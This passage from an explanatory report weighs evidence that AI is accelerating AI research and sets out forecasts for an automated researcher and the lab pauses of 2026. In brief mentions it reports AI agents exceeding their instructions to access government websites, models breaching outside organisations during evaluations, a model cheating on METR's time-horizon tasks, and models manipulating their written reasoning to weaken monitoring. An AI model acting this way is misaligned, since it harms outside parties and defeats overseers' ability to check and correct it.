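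The two November statements concern different things, although they look contradictory. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic assessed one model. In the filing, it said it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing after she read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

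Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations. Research takes months to show up in a model's scores, so a company that waited for a clear trend would be making safety decisions about work it had already done. Anthropic admitted in its filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than of how fast its models are improving, because a forecast is hard for anyone else to check and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when.

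### How a tenfold gain shrinks

Amdahl's law gives the first reason why a large uplift can have a small effect. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose that AI speeds up 80% of a researcher's work tenfold. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job now takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, and the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast.

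Computing power for experiments is another limit. Greenblatt estimates the pace of algorithmic progress as

$$L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is how much faster people work and $E$ is how much more computing power they have for experiments. A lab whose researchers are 3.6 times as fast, but which has no extra chips, makes algorithmic progress about $3.6^{0.55} \approx 2.0$ times as fast. He also attributes a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall speed-up is therefore

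$$\frac{2}{3} \times 2.0 + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.7$$

With Greenblatt's exponents, a tenfold gain on most of the work makes progress 1.7 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents and thinks the one for labour could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7, which would put the result anywhere from 1.3 to 2.0.

This formula gives a pace about 2.9 times as fast for the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, well above the roughly 1.7 times attributable to AI in METR's figures. Researchers would need to work only about 3.8 times as fast to produce that 1.7. Some of the gap is probably due to delay, since the models METR analysed depended on research from earlier months, when uplift was lower. Staff may also be overestimating their uplift again.

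Anthropic's cruder conversion fits better. Raising a twelvefold uplift to the power of 0.19 gives a pace 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that a true 40-fold speed-up of labour would only double progress, but he allowed that Anthropic might be right about its poll if "40" on the poll meant much less than 40 in reality. The close match may be luck, given how uncertain METR's figures are, but it suggests that labs should calibrate the answers to such polls rather than treat them as a measure of output.

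Researchers judge uplift by comparing their output with what it would be without AI. The change from one year to the next is smaller, because they already had AI at the start of the year. If uplift rises from twofold to fourfold in a year, labour is only twice as fast as it was the year before. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Finally, ideas get harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. AI may already be supplying some of the extra effort the labs need, in which case the steady public trend would have slowed without it.

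### Whether the feedback sustains itself

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next, so a single lasting doubling of a lab's speed would not be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback must be for an explosion to occur.

Their basic model follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements to the algorithms. At the same time, past improvements affect how hard the next one is to find. Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which it improves and $C$ for the capability of AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

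$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the direct effect of past improvements. The product covers the loop through AI.

For example, suppose that the direct effect is 0.5, and that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI capable enough to raise the rate of improvement by another 0.3%. The total is then 0.8. Each gain makes the lab improve faster in absolute terms, but percentage growth slows unless the lab adds people or chips. If the loop through AI strengthens to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up without extra resources. This may not last, because the loop could weaken once the lab runs short of data, chips or people with good judgement.

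Cunningham and colleagues put this condition in terms a lab could measure, estimating that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. From the uplift engineers report, they calculate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. By this estimate, the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

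Compounding makes the difference larger than it looks. If the index rises 15 points in a year, a return of 9% multiplies research productivity by

$$1.09^{15} \approx 3.6$$

while a return of 15% multiplies it by about 8. An acceleration that sustains itself would therefore need AI to make researchers roughly eight times as productive every year, at the current pace of the index.

Anthropic's later polls allow a rough update. Reported uplift tripled from fourfold in March to twelvefold by October. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's internal score would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months, which gives a return of about 7% per point ($3^{1/17} \approx 1.07$). If the score rose by only 8 points, the return would be 15%, right at the threshold. Faster progress in the scores makes the feedback look weaker, because the same increase in uplift required a bigger increase in capability.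 This estimate is no more reliable than the polls, but it shows that a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't by itself put the lab over the threshold.

A lab could reach the point where each AI improvement leads to a larger one before anyone sees faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this process to an epidemic. Its model has a reproduction number, which is above 1 when a small improvement leads to larger ones in the next development cycle and below 1 when it leads to smaller ones. The number can rise above 1 while progress still looks ordinary, just as an infection can start to spread while there are few cases.

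Cunningham and one colleague on the paper work at METR. In a research note, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and a first draft. METR lists several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or chips, but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

Naam is more doubtful in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong (15 divided by 9). The two calculations define strength differently, but the size of the gap suggests that neither number is very reliable.

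Naam also argued in September that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns would require ever more chips and money, and that the data showed no sign of acceleration. METR's November report weakens his claim about the data, at least for Anthropic. It does much less to weaken his argument about diminishing returns, which concerns what happens after the first speed-up.

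Amodei claimed the same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI's role in building AI had made progress "drastically faster". He could see unreleased models and internal data that Naam couldn't. He may also have had a reason to exaggerate, because his company was preparing to go public, although calling for the industry to slow down isn't an obvious way to attract investors. METR's estimate supports him if a doubling counts as drastic, which seems fair because it means two years of progress in one.

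So Amodei can be right about the current pace while Naam is right that it won't lead to runaway acceleration. A lab that stays exactly twice as fast for two years makes four years of progress, which would be a dramatic change for everyone else but not an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion notes that METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on private data, so even the claim about the current pace requires some trust.

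The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks research could change suddenly. According to Noahpinion, he points to mathematics, where AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to, in his account, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He expects AI research to advance the same way, through persistence and easy discoveries that remain to be made. The comparison is weakest where experiments are slow. A mathematician can check a proof without training anything, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Patel's case would be much stronger if agents learned to predict those failures.

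### What would count as evidence

The simplest sign of a speedup would be a steeper trend in public scores. If the frontier rose 30 points a year instead of 15, it would be 15 points higher after a year, far more than the uncertainty in a single score. The faster trend would need to hold across several models from more than one company, to rule out one lab catching up. It would be more convincing if it appeared on tests that developers hadn't tuned their models for.

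A steeper trend could have causes other than AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Suppose a lab's pace of algorithmic progress doubles in a year when its experiments also get four times as many chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, the extra chips alone would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, so AI would account for little of the increase. If the lab had barely added chips or staff, AI would be the likely cause.

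To show that the acceleration sustains itself, the labs would have to find that each point of capability adds at least as much to research productivity as the threshold requires, and that growth keeps speeding up even after they account for extra people and computing power. The pace also depends on the length of a development cycle, because gains compound far more slowly if they take a year to reach the next model than if they take a month.

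A randomised trial would show how much of the uplift is real. A lab could choose twenty similar projects, give half the teams its newest agents and the other half last year's, then have people judge the results without knowing which agents each team had used. This would measure the change from one year's agents to the next, which is what matters for the trend. Volunteers might be hard to find, since developers in METR's study had already started holding back tasks they might have to do without AI.

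## When do forecasters now expect an automated researcher, and what could delay it?

Several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* once again expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided the labs don't deliberately slow down. Most other forecasters give later dates, and one panel of experts doesn't expect general AI until around 2050. The labs did slow down several times in 2026, after incidents involving their own agents, but this has probably delayed them by only weeks or a few months.

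### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. (Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put more than half of the probability after it.) By early 2026 the dates had moved later, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

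In April 2026 he brought that median forward to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (AI Productivity, 2026). An automated coder could still need people to decide what to research, so an automated researcher would probably come later.

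The group also compared real events with its scenario. It first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. If every step took proportionally longer, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in about December 2028 at the first rate and June 2028 at the second, instead of September 2027.

These grades average very different measures. The blog Second Thoughts points out that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the group put uplift at only 17% of its prediction. Uplift matters most for the scenario's later dates. Lab revenue was at 80%, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since passed the prediction.

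By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their preferred method. They had been using METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, but it was unclear what time horizon such a coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the extra output that AI provides. For example, when an engineer's uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, that extra output doubles from 0.5 to 1. If it keeps doubling at regular intervals, uplift will next be 3, then 5.

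In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

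METR's estimates imply that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

That lead depends on how you convert between the measures. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to AI progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, this multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, passing 2.4 around autumn 2026. By this conversion, Anthropic is roughly on schedule. Either would be a big change from 17%.

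The group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
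| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on the same company and the same few months. If Anthropic's true speed-up were only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI would be progressing about 1.24 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so that would give him little reason to change his mind.

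The February date seems the least plausible. In a typical simulation that produces it, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. OpenAI's researchers still complained in the autumn that their agents lacked taste, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good ideas within hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but they would have to be much better for the February date to be right. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, their model gave a later date. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

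Others drew similar conclusions from METR's report. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the labs were already describing the acceleration.

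Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have published a new date. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still gives his forecast as 2027, using his wording from 2024.

### Extending METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons allow a simpler estimate that anyone can redo. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Suppose that an automated researcher should be able to do a month's work, or about 167 hours, equally reliably. The horizon then has to double

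$$\log_2\frac{167}{3.1} \approx 5.75$$

times. METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a month in about March 2028. If it doubles every seven, it does so in about August 2029.

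The first date is also OpenAI's target for its automated researcher, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the choice of one month of work as the threshold was arbitrary. Raising it to three months would take another 1.6 doublings and move the dates to September 2028 and July 2030. A lower standard of reliability would make the dates earlier. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings short of a month. At the faster rate, the 50% horizon would reach a month by mid-2027, and at the slower rate by spring 2028.

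METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it will be hard to tell whether the trend continues. Cheating made its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, and METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra or any later model. The forecast therefore projects two years of growth with almost no good data since the spring.

The tasks are also cleaner than most research, and AI companies can train models on this kind of work. Wiblin adds that the people METR timed were new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might need far less time, perhaps a tenth in some cases. He also describes a rule of thumb at METR that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Trying again doesn't help with that last group, so a lab would still need people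 for those tasks.

Time horizons vary a lot with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on a class of programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, the 50% horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. If the 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor, a lab would need another 1 to 1.6 doublings before AI could do a month of its ordinary work. At four months per doubling, that would be July to September 2028.

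Alternatively, the doublings could speed up. If each took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 80% horizon would reach one month in October 2027. In August, Lifland and colleagues called such acceleration a major source of disagreement, since small differences in the assumed curve can lead to very different dates.

### Why other forecasts are later

Chan and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, wrote in September that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is close to the faster estimate based on METR's time horizons, but a system that completes such projects needn't be better than the best human researchers.

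Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are mostly later. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the community forecast in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Many of the same people presumably answered both questions, so the four-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought about 80% likely, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

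| Forecaster | Milestone | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | Median of mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | April and May 2026 | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
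| Chan and colleagues | AI that automates months-long research projects | September 2026 | Perhaps mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. AI may master AI research years before it masters every other profession, so the experts could expect AGI in 2050 and still expect an automated researcher in the 2030s.

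But different definitions can't explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050. In the last row of the table, AI has to beat the top experts, which is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues think such an AI has a fair chance of arriving before 2028. They must disagree with the panel about how fast AI will improve, particularly after it takes over AI research. The panel also answered months before METR published its report on Anthropic, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

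### Chips, power and research taste

The supply of computing power may matter more as AI takes over more of the labour, and OpenAI expects it to as other bottlenecks shrink. Wiblin says the world's AI computing power has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows only about 20% a year. The rest of the growth has to come from better chips and factories switching to AI chips, and factories can't keep switching forever. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half, although old chips normally get cheaper.

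Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress gives a sense of what a shortage would cost. If a lab had only half the computing power it expected for experiments, its researchers would have to work

$$2^{0.45/0.55} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast to keep up the same pace. Even that may not be enough if the experiments can't get much smaller.

New chips also need electricity. The data centres that OpenAI had committed to by October 2025 would use about as much electricity as thirty large nuclear reactors produce. If a power plant or grid connection is delayed, chips sit idle however good the lab's AI researchers are.

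METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further, according to The Indian Express. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is. A lab can also have enough chips to double its pace but not to increase it tenfold.

Research taste could cause a longer delay than any of these, because labs make big training decisions too rarely for models to learn from them by trial and error. Lifland and colleagues assume in their straight-line estimate that AI's taste will keep improving anyway.

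### The pauses of 2026

Labs can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 they did so several times. On 20 July, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

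On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some work on the model and slowing its development. OpenAI also moved staff and computing power towards safety, as Heath (2026) described in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

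Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It stopped training its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the new version's greater persistence in completing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

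OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model and got a later version. If all the pauses together delayed OpenAI's research by two months, a March 2028 target would move to May 2028. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers kept working on other things.

OpenAI's own data show how easily this happens. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures are enough to work out the total. If Astra-class models had been using $A$ chips and other models $B$, then

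$$0.172B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592A$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The restriction could still have served OpenAI's aim of keeping a dangerous model in a more secure environment, since moving other work elsewhere needn't interfere with that. But it probably did little to slow AI progress, because a training method that researchers develop on a smaller model might work on Astra a month later. The data also cover only a single week, and the restrictions could slow research more if they lasted long enough for researchers to run out of useful work on other models.

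Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way around this problem. Companies would log what they use their chips for and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. OpenAI's shift from Astra to other models wouldn't count as slowing down under this scheme if the new work was also capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think a company could cheat the basic version, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

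### Slowing down together

A lab that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement asking for an international effort to find ways to manage the speed of AI development.

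The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes Pachocki's proposal that governments require common safety standards, enforced by outside auditors or agencies. One reason is that OpenAI checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out, which he thinks is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their reasoning or working without it. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly determine how fast labs can go.

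By late November, the outside evaluators were the most concrete result. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but says their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators could discover that a lab is going too fast, but these agreements do not appear to let them stop it.

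Labs would also have to agree on what to limit. Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI has published its own figures as a first step. A limit on perplexity would cover some improvements in algorithms, which a cap on computing power alone would miss. But perplexity only measures pre-training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, so a limit on perplexity would have done almost nothing to slow it.

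A more basic problem with full RSI is that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to reach it safely. It can't assume that safety research will keep up with capabilities, and says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. The March 2028 target doesn't depend on solving this, because it allows for human supervision. A lab could have an AI that is better than all its researchers and still make it wait for their approval. *AI 2027* would then be right about the automated researcher but wrong about the speed of progress afterwards.
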